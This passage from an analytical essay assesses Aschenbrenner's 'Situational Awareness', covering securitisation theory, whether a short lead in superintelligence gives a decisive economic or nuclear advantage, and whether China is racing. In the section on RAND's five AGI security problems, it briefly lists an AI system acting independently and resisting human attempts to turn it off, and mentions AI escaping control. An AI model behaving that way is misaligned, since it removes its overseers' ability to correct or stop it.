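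Karnofsky also took the competition frame seriously, so the contrast is only partial. Aschenbrenner answered a question that Karnofsky had left open. The contrast fits Amodei's and Altman's essays less well.

### How an issue becomes a matter of security

Scholars of international relations use the term securitisation for restatements like this one, which present an issue as a threat to survival so that measures beyond normal politics become acceptable.

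Migration is a familiar example. A country can deal with asylum seekers through its courts, housing offices and aid budget, and politicians can argue about the cost as they do with schools. But if a minister persuades voters that the arrivals threaten the nation's survival, sending warships or detaining people without trial may seem reasonable, even though no more people are arriving than before. The nation is the referent object, the thing whose survival is supposedly at stake. The minister needs enough authority to make the claim, and the audience has to accept it.

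Ole Wæver, one of the theory's founders, also uses migration as an example. In the University of Sydney's *How should world leaders protect us* (2020), he says the theory is mostly "a warning to think twice", not a how-to guide. He wants people to ask what they would give up by treating something as a security issue, and whether they could handle it better as a humanitarian one.

*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) explains that calling an issue securitised means that someone's portrayal of it as a threat has persuaded people. The portrayal may be true or false, so one can think twice about it without deciding that the threat is imaginary.

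The referent object can also be a civilisation or the whole of humanity, a case that Wæver and his colleague Barry Buzan call macrosecuritisation. A well-known AI example is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement from 2023, which put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Karnofsky's series is harder to classify because he argued that humanity's future was at stake but mostly asked for things that ordinary politics can supply, such as diplomacy and research. Aschenbrenner therefore changed the referent object and was also prepared to go further beyond normal politics.

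### Sears's ten threats to humanity

The political scientist Nathan Sears used this theory to ask why states so often fail to act against dangers to everyone. He had just finished his doctorate at the University of Toronto when he died in a fire in Montreal in March 2023, aged 35. His dissertation covers ten attempts to get the great powers to treat something as a threat to humanity:

- **At least partly successful:** the ozone hole, biological weapons, the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries, and nuclear winter (the fear that smoke from burning cities would block out sunlight and ruin harvests).
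- **Unsuccessful:** international control of atomic energy, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, global warming, the climate emergency, biodiversity loss and AI.

Sears says an attempt to present an issue as an existential threat to humanity fails when someone with a reasonable claim to speak on it makes the case and offers a way to survive, but states don't do enough to reduce or neutralise the danger. In his abstract, which appears on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, he attributes success or failure mainly to whether the great powers reach a consensus. The decision falls to them because no world government can act for humanity. They may find room to agree if they see humanity as the thing to protect, but if each puts its own nation first, they fear one another more than the common danger and the attempt fails.

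His clearest example is the attempt to put atomic energy under international control after the Second World War, which leading scientists and many politicians supported. The American proposal of 1946, the Baruch Plan, failed partly because the Soviet Union would not give up building its own bomb while the United States had one.

Sears names three conditions that help determine which reading prevails: how stable the distribution of power between countries is, how much power domestic groups have to press a security reading on the state, and what political leaders believe about the threat. He studied three of the ten cases in depth: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the negotiations over the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014. AI was on his list of failures more than a year before Aschenbrenner published his essay.

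### Futerman's case against the essay

In July 2024, Gideon Futerman applied Sears's theory to *Situational Awareness* and concluded that Aschenbrenner was promoting the kind of national-security framing that had accompanied past failures. A few months later, *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) called a race to superintelligence self-defeating.

Futerman's evidence includes a word count of Aschenbrenner's essay, in which "national security" appears 31 times and "humanity" six times. Of seven uses of "existential", only one clearly referred to the danger that AGI poses to humanity, while three were about an "existential race" with China. He also points out that two of the three tenets of "AGI realism" concern American security and leadership. The scenario that most worries Aschenbrenner is one in which China or another adversary steals an automated AI researcher just before the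 intelligence explosion. Futerman allows that Aschenbrenner isn't simply a nationalist and seems to believe that American values would be good for the world. But he doubts that this makes much practical difference, since during the Cold War defending the free world and defending the nation often looked identical.

Futerman's main argument is that Aschenbrenner's essay helps create the race it describes. Aschenbrenner presented the government project as a forecast. Futerman replies that the project is unlikely unless someone first persuades the government that national survival depends on it, which Aschenbrenner is trying to do. Once officials believe that, Futerman argues, they will race whether or not they have a real competitor. They will begin to see safety standards and evaluations, which are justified even without an emergency, as distractions. They will make decisions in secret, and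 scientists who urge caution will lose influence, as atomic scientists did in the 1940s.

Futerman makes a related objection to the plan to use a lead for safety. Getting the lead requires convincing the state that supremacy is vital, but using it for safety requires the state to be willing to slow down. He notes that the Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb project had failed, and that Americans later believed in a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist. These examples show that a security establishment can keep racing when no rival is close. They don't show that it always will, and the arms control agreements of the 1980s, which Aschenbrenner cites, are evidence that rivals sometimes slow down.

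One of Futerman's arguments has held up poorly. He thought AGI might cost so much that only a government afraid for its survival would pay for it. If so, frightening governments would bring AGI closer. But spending on AI infrastructure already rivals the American defence budget, and companies have driven it without needing a national emergency or a merged national project.

Futerman also uses a thought experiment to show that people construct security threats. A country would not bomb a coal-fired power station across the border because its pollution killed ten of its citizens a year, yet it might bomb a base that had fired a missile and killed five. The example illustrates how little the response depends on the number of deaths. But a missile is evidence of hostile intent, and more missiles may follow, so the different reactions aren't arbitrary. A government could likewise have reasons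 to fear a rival's AI programme that don't depend on anyone's rhetoric.

### How far the history supports him

Sears defines failure only by whether states did enough to reduce the danger. The definition doesn't mention national security, so the cases could have contradicted Sears's argument. It may still look circular, partly because Futerman writes that national readings are dangerous by definition if they lead to failure.

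Applying the definition is harder because a historian has to decide which reading won in Washington or Moscow. If the main evidence is that the government kept building weapons, the historian has inferred the cause from the effect.

People can also disagree about which attempts succeeded. Haydn Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, a tribute in the journal Global Policy, asked whether the Biological Weapons Convention belongs among the successes, given that the Soviet Union cheated and ran the largest biological weapons programme ever. He also thought Sears had missed a good example of cooperation, the control of anti-ballistic missiles. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, write that no attempt of this kind on nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded so far, whereas Sears thinks two of the nuclear attempts at least partly succeeded.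 Four of the ten cases are also about nuclear weapons and two are about the climate, so they provide far fewer than ten independent tests.

A bigger problem is that the military advantage of nuclear weapons could explain both why leaders talked about national survival and why they failed to cooperate. Governments could replace the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer without becoming weaker than a rival, but giving up the bomb while a rival kept it would have left them weaker. If AI offers a similar advantage, writers who say so may have little effect on what happens.

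Sears's own theory partly allows for this, because essayists can do little about the distribution of power between countries, though persuasion could affect his other two conditions. Persuasion may also matter most early on. Matthew Rendall's research, summarised in *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, builds on Sears. When nuclear weapons were new, people disagreed about whether they threatened humanity at all. Truman was only half convinced, and Stalin seems never to have considered international control. By the time the danger was widely accepted, institutions had grown up around the weapons and made them hard to remove. This supports Futerman's worry about settling on a national reading of AI too soon, although Rendall attributes much of the lock-in to early doubts about the danger.

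Non-proliferation is the hardest case to fit into a simple contrast between national interests and humanity's. The 1968 treaty let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them and asked all others not to acquire them. The United States and the Soviet Union could both support that for selfish reasons, since neither wanted more nuclear-armed neighbours or enemies. Non-proliferation therefore seems at least partly a success of national security reasoning.

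Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells reach a similar conclusion from the history of biological weapons. States first dismantled their own programmes for national security reasons, and only later negotiated the convention. The United States, for example, gave up its programme to make adversaries less likely to acquire such weapons. On this view, a national reading can lead to a wider one, and the most important factor is which threat the government has in mind. Two rivals that both fear a third danger can cooperate without caring about humanity, but cooperation is much harder when each regards the other as the danger. Futerman's objection still applies in this narrower form, because Aschenbrenner presents China as the danger.

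Speaking for humanity has its own risks. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, ask whether Sears's approach would safeguard humanity or globalise power. For example, a government could justify worldwide surveillance by declaring an emergency on everyone's behalf. Sears had worried about this too, and Belfield quotes him asking who defines "humanity", and for what ends.

### Can word counts show what a text argues?

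Futerman's numbers are suggestive but crude. The phrase "national security" appears 31 times in a 165-page essay, or about once every five pages. Some of those uses may only refer to a group of officials, and a writer who cares about humanity can write "everyone" or "the world" instead. Futerman doesn't provide a comparable count for Karnofsky, so there is no baseline. His count of "existential" is more informative because he looked at what each use referred to, but there are only seven uses.

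The passage about the stolen AI researcher presents China as the threat. But Aschenbrenner also fears that a thief in a hurry would take less care over safety, so even there he is partly afraid of the technology itself. His recommendations are better evidence for Futerman's view. He proposes an American lead as the answer to the danger from AI and says very little about the alternatives. Futerman complains that Aschenbrenner dismisses a pause in a few words and then uses the need to beat China as a further reason against one.

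Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells checked the classification more systematically. They applied 30 codes, such as "adversary" and "regulation", to 25 texts from American government bodies, technical organisations and news outlets, looked at which codes occurred together, and interpreted the passages. They also classed Aschenbrenner's essay as national securitisation, in which the free world is the thing to protect and the United States is under threat as its representative. Most of the other technical and scientific texts treated humanity as the thing to protect, so the essay was unusual for its genre. They thank Futerman for commenting on their drafts, so their check was not fully independent.

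### Was the race already there?

Aschenbrenner's defenders can reply, with good evidence, that he described a rivalry that existed long before he wrote about it. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells counted 696 references to China in a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the ideas of imminent AGI, a sudden takeoff and a decisive strategic advantage became popular in American policy circles after ChatGPT's release. Some of the officials involved came from the same intellectual world as Karnofsky's readers. Jason Matheny, for example, researched existential risk at Oxford before working at the commission.

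But the government had not settled on a single view of AI when Aschenbrenner took a side. In the commission's report, about 11% of the material Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded was about militarisation and about 3% was about regulation. In President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, the figures were about 2% and 20%.

Countries can also be rivals without fighting for survival. According to an analysis published by the Lowy Institute, whether AI development is a race depends on whether AI will be a more important weapon than nuclear weapons, and on whether the United States and China are in a struggle like the Second World War or a long contest like the Cold War. Getting the bomb first would have mattered enormously in the Second World War, but it is less clear that coming second or third made much difference in the Cold War. Officials in 2024 could see competition over chips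 and talent, but the claim that the loser might never recover was a prediction.

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had raised this problem years earlier in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, which they drafted in 2017 and presented in 2018. They worried that talk of a race, separately from an actual race, could lead developers to cut corners on safety and governance and make conflict more likely. A laboratory that believes a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry even if the belief is false. They granted that race talk "also reflects real shifts in strategy", and asked what researchers could do about it and how people might describe the effort to build powerful AI in ways that encouraged collaboration.

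Describing AI development as a race can therefore be partly accurate and still make things worse. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports that experts writing for a Cambridge University project have since likewise argued that race framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can be self-fulfilling.

This would not worry someone who believes that China will race whatever America does. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* identifies that belief as the more common defence of racing, and if it is true, the essay would have done little to make China race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reject it. They argue that a country makes its opponent substantially less likely to race by holding back, and may provoke the race it feared if it doesn't. The disagreement is about how far Chinese policy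 responds to American words and actions, which a close reading of Aschenbrenner can't settle. Even if Chinese policy doesn't respond at all, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's worry about American developers cutting corners would remain.

A different defence is that governments act only on national interest, so an appeal to humanity would have achieved nothing. Futerman concedes that the national reading of superintelligence may be easier to promote, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think that getting one state to act is usually a more feasible first step than starting a multilateral effort. But national interest doesn't have to mean racing. An American government that feared AI-designed pathogens could require safeguards on what models can do in biology, which would make other countries safer too. Tighter security for model weights, which Aschenbrenner wanted most of all, would keep them from terrorists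 as well as from China. Loss of control would endanger Americans too, so a government that took it seriously would have a selfish reason to seek limits that bound both its rivals and itself.

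## Would the first country to reach superintelligence gain a decisive advantage?

It makes sense to describe AI as a race for survival if the loser really would be at the winner's mercy. Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of a couple of years would have that effect, and that a few months might be enough. Against a country with nuclear weapons, four things would have to be true at once:

1. AI improves so suddenly that a short lead in time is a huge lead in ability.
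2. The rival can't close the gap by stealing the technology, copying it or inventing it independently.
3. The leader can turn research into working weapons, in large numbers, before the rival adapts.
4. Those weapons can stop the rival's second-strike forces from retaliating.

A long lead during a very fast intelligence explosion might satisfy all four conditions, but a lead of a few months probably wouldn't. The condition about nuclear weapons is doubtful in either case.

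Katzke and Futerman treat a sudden jump in military power and the defeat of nuclear deterrents as essential to a decisive advantage. If AI improved military power gradually, they argue, other countries could run their own projects and stay roughly level. They add that if AI fell short of superintelligence, the advantage might go to the country that spreads it through its economy, which need not be the one that develops it first.

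Some early critics disputed Aschenbrenner's dates. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, doubted that AGI would arrive by 2027, partly because the language models of the time could not reason about unfamiliar problems or multiply long numbers. Models have since overcome many of those limits. But even if AGI arrives early, that would not show how much advantage a lead would give a country.

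### What a lead is worth in weapons

In Aschenbrenner's scenario, a century of progress happens in a decade, which is a tenfold speed-up. At that rate, a two-year lead would become a gap of about 20 years, roughly the size of the gap he sees in the Gulf War. A two-month lead would become a gap of only about 20 months, and few wars have been decided by one side having equipment 20 months newer than the other's.

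| Speed-up in military research | Two-year lead | Six-month lead | Two-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 6 years | 18 months | 6 months |
| 10 times | 20 years | 5 years | 20 months |
| 40 times | 80 years | 20 years | almost 7 years |
| 120 times | 240 years | 60 years | 20 years |

Six months would be worth 20 years only if research ran 40 times as fast as it used to, producing a century of progress every two and a half years. For two months to be worth as much, it would have to run 120 times as fast. Both are much stronger claims than a century of progress in a decade, which requires a tenfold speed-up.

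The table assumes a steady pace of progress, which is a little unfair to Aschenbrenner, because his claim about months depends on progress accelerating. In an intelligence explosion the pace would keep rising, so two months near the end could matter more than a year near the beginning.

Forecasts of how much AI will speed up AI research are nearer the top of the table. Aschenbrenner forecasts a speedup of about threefold for 2027. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma 2026), uses an estimate that automating AI research would make software progress three to six times faster. Weapons research would probably speed up less than this at first. Researchers can test a new algorithm on a computer, but a new interceptor needs materials, a test range and test flights, which take time however capable the designer is. Better simulations and robots would help, but the robots would have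 to be built first.

Armed forces also have to make the weapons and learn to use them. Aschenbrenner imagines compressing the twentieth century so that an army goes from horses and trenches to modern tanks "in a couple years". That would take new factories, new supply lines and officers who knew how to use tanks. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, argues that machines can observe a battlefield and strike targets, but people still have to supply the judgment about goals and values that guides a military decision. This argument is stronger than Lindsay's estimate that the chance of AGI by 2041 is approximately zero, which looks far too low after the progress of the past year. Even if a superintelligent system gave better advice than any general, a government would still have to decide whether to trust it with a war.

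### What a lead is worth in money

If two countries start with economies of the same size, and the leader's grows at 30% a year for ten years while its rival's grows at 3%, the leader's economy ends up about ten times as large as its rival's.

If the rival instead starts growing at 30% two years after the leader does, it ends the decade at about 8.7 times its original size, and the leader is only about 1.6 times as rich. The ratio stays at 1.6 as long as both keep growing at the same rate. A gap of that size would matter in a long conflict, but it wouldn't allow one country to dictate terms to the other. The economic advantage is therefore decisive only if the leader can stop its rival from reaching the same growth rate.

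Growth of 30% is also much higher than most economists expect. In a growth model from RAND, embracing AI agents could raise economic growth by 3.8 percentage points. If the leader grew at 6.8% for a decade and the rival got nothing from AI, the leader would be only about 1.4 times as rich as the rival.

A better argument for a lasting economic advantage comes from Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which considers what would happen if growth kept accelerating. Once AI and robots can do all the work, a country can spend its output on building more of them, which then produce more output. In the simplest version, an economy twice as large grows twice as fast, so an initial lead keeps widening and the largest economy eventually produces nearly everything.

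Trade makes a decisive advantage harder to gain. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and the rest of the world could outgrow it by trading among themselves. To pull away, a country or bloc would need more than half of world output. Forethought thinks the United States could plausibly reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and the United States and its allies already produce more than half. Breaking off trade would be expensive, since no country can make advanced chips alone, but a country whose economy doubled every year would soon make up the loss.

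Forethought considers the spread of technology a more serious obstacle. Countries behind the frontier can copy what the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 built on training techniques that American companies had developed. American companies would also have strong reasons to sell their AI abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are there. If an American system showed workers in a German factory how to build advanced robots, those robots would be in Germany. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading, which would include banning many profitable sales by its own companies.

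A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replied that spies, leaks and imitation work at an ordinary human pace, so if the leader were progressing at a hundred times the normal speed, ideas would not leak a hundred times faster. This reply is good if the rival can only pick up ideas gradually, as Japanese and Chinese firms once did, but much weaker if a spy can copy a finished model, since the rival would then have an equally fast researcher of its own.

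This is a particular problem for Aschenbrenner, who thought Chinese agents could easily steal from American laboratories. Even if the laboratories tightened their security as he wanted, they would have to keep their secrets for years while companies tried to sell the technology. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* suggests that being first "may not prove decisive" as the most advanced models become more accessible.

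### When does an early lead last?

Sytsma's report examines which early leads fade and which become permanent. It models a leader and a follower that can differ in how good their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have. A gain in any of these can lead to gains in the others. Better AI leads to wider use, developers learn from that use how to improve the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. But imitation and the spread of technology narrow the gap.

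Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different assumptions. In about a fifth of the runs, the economies converged. In about half, the leader was at least 100 times richer within 20 years. In the remaining runs the gap was technically unstable, but after 20 years the leader was only about 30% richer on average.

These shares don't measure how likely each outcome is. The model samples the strength of AI's self-improvement evenly from a range in which five eighths of the values make a technological lead self-reinforcing, so many runaway victories are almost guaranteed. Sytsma describes the results as structural dynamics under idealised conditions, not precise forecasts. The model also assumes that AGI can replace human labour perfectly, works reliably and stays under control.

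In Sytsma's runs, about 96% of the hundredfold gaps between the leader and the follower involved self-reinforcing progress in AI, and those gaps took about ten years on average to appear. Nearly all the others came from a slower loop in which the leader kept reinvesting its income in hardware. Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times richer. A strong effort to restrict the leader's hardware and slow its research prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the runs without an intelligence explosion, but in only about 12% of those with one.

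A permanent economic lead is possible, and much more likely if AI speeds up its own development and the benefits don't spread to other countries. Ten years is consistent with Aschenbrenner's expectation that the leader's economy would "trounce" its rivals' within a decade, but it doesn't support the idea that a few months would be enough.

### Does it matter who invents it first?

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks the American and Chinese governments both put too much weight on inventing things first. *The Innovation Fallacy* (Ding 2024) explains that technologies such as electricity raise productivity only after many industries have adopted them. On this view, a country gains power by spreading a technology through its economy, and the country that does this best may not be the inventor.

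Ding's evidence comes from earlier industrial revolutions. Ding sides with economic historians who attribute Britain's rise more to the use of iron machinery across many industries than to the cotton textile inventions often credited for it, such as the spinning jenny. Britain's rivals offered better advanced training in science, but Britain had mechanics' institutes that taught practical skills to far more people. The United States followed a similar pattern about a century later. American firms used machine tools in almost every branch of industry, although they did not make the most sophisticated machinery. By 1907, American manufacturing had more than twice as much machine power per worker as Britain's or Germany's.

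This history supports the idea that a rival could catch up with the inventor, or even overtake it. Ding writes that no country monopolised the foundational technologies of the past, and concludes that the United States can't cut China off from AI. The United States could still keep its advantage. Ding thought it was better placed than China to spread AI, partly because 159 of its universities employed at least one researcher who had published in a leading AI venue, compared with 29 in China. The policy implication is to put more effort into training workers and helping small firms use AI, and less into guarding inventions.

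This argument may apply less well to superintelligence. Earlier machines could not install themselves or teach people to use them. A country with millions of AI systems working as engineers might need to train far fewer people, so adoption could take much less time than the decades Ding expects. Hospitals, courts and regulators might still be slow to change, but a government at war could override some of their resistance.

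The other reason concerns weapons. Ding (2023) told the Senate that his argument applied especially to economic competition and had "less bearing" on other ways AI could affect national security. An army could use a new cyberweapon without waiting for the rest of the economy to adopt AI. Ding's history is therefore good evidence against a decisive economic advantage, at least if progress is fairly gradual, and weaker evidence against a decisive military one.

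### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

Even an enormous economic advantage has not given countries much control over enemies with nuclear weapons. The United States and South Korea have a combined economy about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, but they have had little success coercing it on issues it cares about. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace gave this example in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. He and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, had written a Foreign Affairs article about whether AI would end nuclear deterrence.

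An attacker could try to take away a rival's ability to retaliate in at least three ways. It could destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons at once, disable the networks that carry the order to launch, or build defences good enough to stop the missiles. AI could help with all three, but each is very difficult.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. The search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and seawater blocks radar, so navies rely mostly on sound. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI might find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors, underwater drones and satellites that look for wakes. But drones have limited endurance, some sensors would have to be placed in waters the rival controls, and a navy could play recordings of a submarine as a decoy. An attacker would also have to find every submarine, because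 one can carry as many as 200 warheads. Winter-Levy cites research by Tom Stefanick, who expects ballistic missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least another 20 years.

From the 1960s to the 1980s, the United States was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea. Even then, it could never have destroyed the whole Soviet nuclear deterrent.

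**Mobile launchers** look more vulnerable. Russia and China carry some of their missiles on large trucks, which hide in tunnels and under bridges. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and AI is well suited to sorting through them. An attacker could destroy a truck without knowing its exact position by bombarding the whole area with nuclear warheads, and a smaller search area would require fewer of them. But even if its AI is worse than the attacker's, the defender can put netting over roads, build decoy trucks or drive its launchers faster.

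Missile defence has less than 30 minutes to stop weapons moving at about 20 times the speed of sound. The attacker can also send decoys, which are often cheaper than the interceptors needed to stop them. According to Winter-Levy, the United States was considering a system that might cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's arsenal, but not Russia's. Aschenbrenner's example of Israel's defence against Iran is less encouraging when the warheads are nuclear, because if a country stopped 99% of 300 warheads, the other three could still destroy three cities.

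Nuclear command networks may be the most promising target for AI, which could find weaknesses in their software. But they are probably among a country's best-protected systems, and governments build in backups. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground. Even cutting off a country's leaders might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions in case a nuclear attack has destroyed the country, and the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

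An attacker would need nearly everything to work at once, and could never rehearse against the real targets. Lalwani imagines someone telling the president that an AI system knows for certain where all of China's nuclear weapons are. The president would have to risk American cities on that claim. AI could also make such certainty harder to achieve. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes researcher Edward Geist's view that AI may improve deception and act as a "fog of war machine".

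Some strategists would see value even in an attack that left an enemy with some of its weapons. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the reasoning that losing two cities is much better than losing 20. Most academics who work on the subject see less value in this, because even a tenth of the Russian arsenal would be devastating. If AI let the United States destroy 90% of an enemy's weapons, American threats might become more credible. But Aschenbrenner claims much more, since he expects the leading country to suffer little harm.

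### The case that deterrence could fail

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a disarming strike has so far been physically possible but too expensive. Much of the cost of aerospace equipment is intellectual labour that AI could do. If AI cut the leader's costs tenfold by the mid-2030s while the rival's stayed the same, the leader could carry out several huge projects at once.

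One project would be a large constellation of radar satellites to look for submarine wakes and mobile launchers. Other satellites would use lasers, which can detect submarines up to 200 metres down in clear weather. Underwater drones would follow any submarine the satellites found, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would shoot down missiles that survived the first strike. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads. Pimpale estimates that a first strike with these missiles might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which could make leaders more willing to order it.

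Cost matters because a defender can usually build another missile more cheaply than an attacker can stop it. Pimpale gives the example of a $1 million missile and a $10 million interceptor. AI might reduce the interceptor's cost to $100,000, and then it would make sense to keep building interceptors.

But that example requires a hundredfold fall in cost. The tenfold fall that Pimpale forecasts would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile. Even a tenfold fall would be hard to achieve. Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend between 49% and 70% of their money on research, administration and sales. If AI made all of that free, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. The remaining savings would have to come from production, which includes materials and physical labour as well as engineering. Pimpale gives some reason to expect savings there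 too. A device that measures which way a satellite is facing can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Large savings therefore seem plausible, but the accounts don't show that they would reach a factor of ten.

These projects would also take years, so a lead of a few months would end before the satellites were in orbit. A rival would notice thousands of new satellites and could respond by building more missiles and submarines, or by trying to disrupt the leader's AI programme. Pimpale thinks an arms build-up would work only for a while, because the country with better AI could keep expanding more cheaply. If that is right, a lead of several years might eventually be decisive.

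A sudden breakthrough in analysing information would be more worrying. The leader might already have the images and signals it needed, and a new AI system could find the rival's launchers in them. The leader wouldn't have to build anything visible, so the rival might not realise it was vulnerable. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very fast AI progress could create periods of vulnerability like this and "could really change the calculus" on deterrence. The danger depends on whether the leader can exploit AI faster than its rival can adapt. Even with very fast progress, they expect politics and bureaucracy to slow the leader, because a government would want to test its systems and rewrite its plans before risking a nuclear war.

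### Advantage without a nuclear strike

Aschenbrenner suggests that the first superintelligent systems might be enough to give a country a decisive advantage, even without satellites and interceptors. He says they could hack into a rival's forces, direct small drone swarms that threatened to kill every enemy leader and official, or design biological weapons aimed at particular ethnic groups. If any of these worked, the leading country wouldn't need years of industrial production, so this is the best defence of the claim that a lead of months could matter.

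The cyber version is the most believable, since software can spread quickly and needs no factory. In testimony for RAND titled *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked senators to imagine a laboratory announcing a model that could do the work of a million elite programmers. Mitre said AGI might make possible a "splendid first cyber strike", which would disable the enemy's ability to retaliate in cyberspace. That would be a major military advantage, but the enemy might still be able to strike back with its submarines.

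To be decisive, a cyberattack would have to reach those nuclear forces as well, and keep them disabled. The attacker would probably need to stay inside the enemy's networks for a long time, and being discovered could start a war. It couldn't test its malware on the real systems, and the defender would also be using AI to find and repair weaknesses. Pimpale, who is much more worried about deterrence than Winter-Levy and Lalwani are, doubts that anyone could hack early-warning systems outright. He expects AI to be more useful for confusing or delaying them. A delay could be very valuable if the attacker were ready to destroy the missiles at the same time, but it would then also need all the other weapons for that strike.

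The threats to leaders and populations have a similar weakness. A government that believed its enemy was about to kill its leaders could delegate the authority to launch, or rely on something like Dead Hand. Either would make an accidental nuclear war more likely, which is a good reason to fear these weapons. But if using them might destroy the country that has them, they don't seem to give it a decisive advantage.

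Some defenders of the premise object to assessing weapons one by one, because they think a superintelligent system would invent things nobody has thought of. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have written, in a passage quoted in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, that a country with sole possession of superintelligence might be as overwhelming "as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs". Nobody can rule this out, and people in 1900 would have struggled to predict the atomic bomb. But the argument gives no reason to choose one length of lead over another, and it assumes that the unknown inventions would help the attacker more than the defender. The historical comparison is also imperfect, since the Spanish had many thousands of local allies and the Aztecs were suffering from smallpox.

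A country with a decisive weapon may not be willing to use it. The United States had the only atomic bombs for several years after 1945 and did not force the Soviet Union to submit, partly because its leaders didn't think the public would tolerate a preventive nuclear attack. It later lost in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite far better technology. These cases suggest that a country could be far ahead of everyone else and still fail to get what it wanted, though superintelligence might make conquest easier and less bloody.

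### One danger among five

Mitre's testimony draws on a paper with Joel Predd, a colleague at RAND. It puts the sudden "wonder weapon" first in a list of five problems that AGI could create for national security:

- **Wonder weapons:** The first country to develop AGI might suddenly gain a decisive capability, such as the cyber strike.
- **Systemic shifts:** AGI could gradually change the balance of power, for example by making it easier to hide forces or to find them.
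- **Empowered nonexperts:** AGI could explain to people without specialist training how to make dangerous weapons.
- **Artificial entities:** An AI system could act independently and resist human attempts to turn it off.
- **Instability:** Countries might start a conflict because they believed that a rival was about to gain an advantage, whether or not it was.

Mitre doesn't say how likely each problem is, but taking all five seriously weakens the case for concentrating on speed. Being first would help most with wonder weapons. For systemic shifts, Mitre thinks the history of military innovation suggests that adopting a technology well matters more than achieving the breakthrough. Winning the race would do little by itself to stop an amateur from making a weapon or an AI system from escaping control, and racing harder could make instability worse.

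A government might reasonably prepare for a wonder weapon it thought unlikely, because the consequences would be so serious. It could do so without trying to build one first. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making America's AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an enemy's new AI weapons. Winter-Levy and Lalwani want governments to check their nuclear systems for weaknesses that advanced AI could exploit. These measures would make it harder for anyone else to gain a decisive advantage and would still be useful if the United States came second.

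## Is China racing for superintelligence?

China is a strong competitor in AI, but there is little public evidence that its government is trying to build superintelligence, and even less that its leaders expect superintelligence to let one country dominate the others. Americans who describe a race often treat these three claims as one. Each needs its own evidence, because a country can be very good at a technology without expecting it to bring global dominance, as China is with solar panels.

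Aschenbrenner distinguished whether China could race from whether it was already racing more clearly than much of the debate that followed. In Situational Awareness he described what China could do "if and when" its Communist Party woke up to AGI, so he evidently didn't think it had done so by June 2024. He compared China to Google, which looked far behind OpenAI when ChatGPT came out in late 2022 but was a serious rival a year and a half later.

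### Can China compete?

When Aschenbrenner wrote, Chinese laboratories seemed to depend heavily on American work. He pointed out that Yi-34B, a Chinese model, had essentially the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2, with a few lines of code changed. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and American technology shares plummeted amid talk of a "Sputnik moment". The panic was probably excessive. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), later analysis suggested that R1's performance was predictable from existing trends, and people still dispute how much the model cost to train.

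Chinese companies have since taken the lead in open-weight models, which anybody can download and run. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI had set the global standard for such models. American companies, including OpenAI, had already changed their decisions about openness in response. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are still Chinese. They are some months behind the strongest American models, so the United States is well short of the two-year lead that Aschenbrenner wanted.

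He was therefore right that China could stay in the contest. But he expected this to take an extraordinary effort by the state, and Chinese companies got this far without any visible national AGI project.

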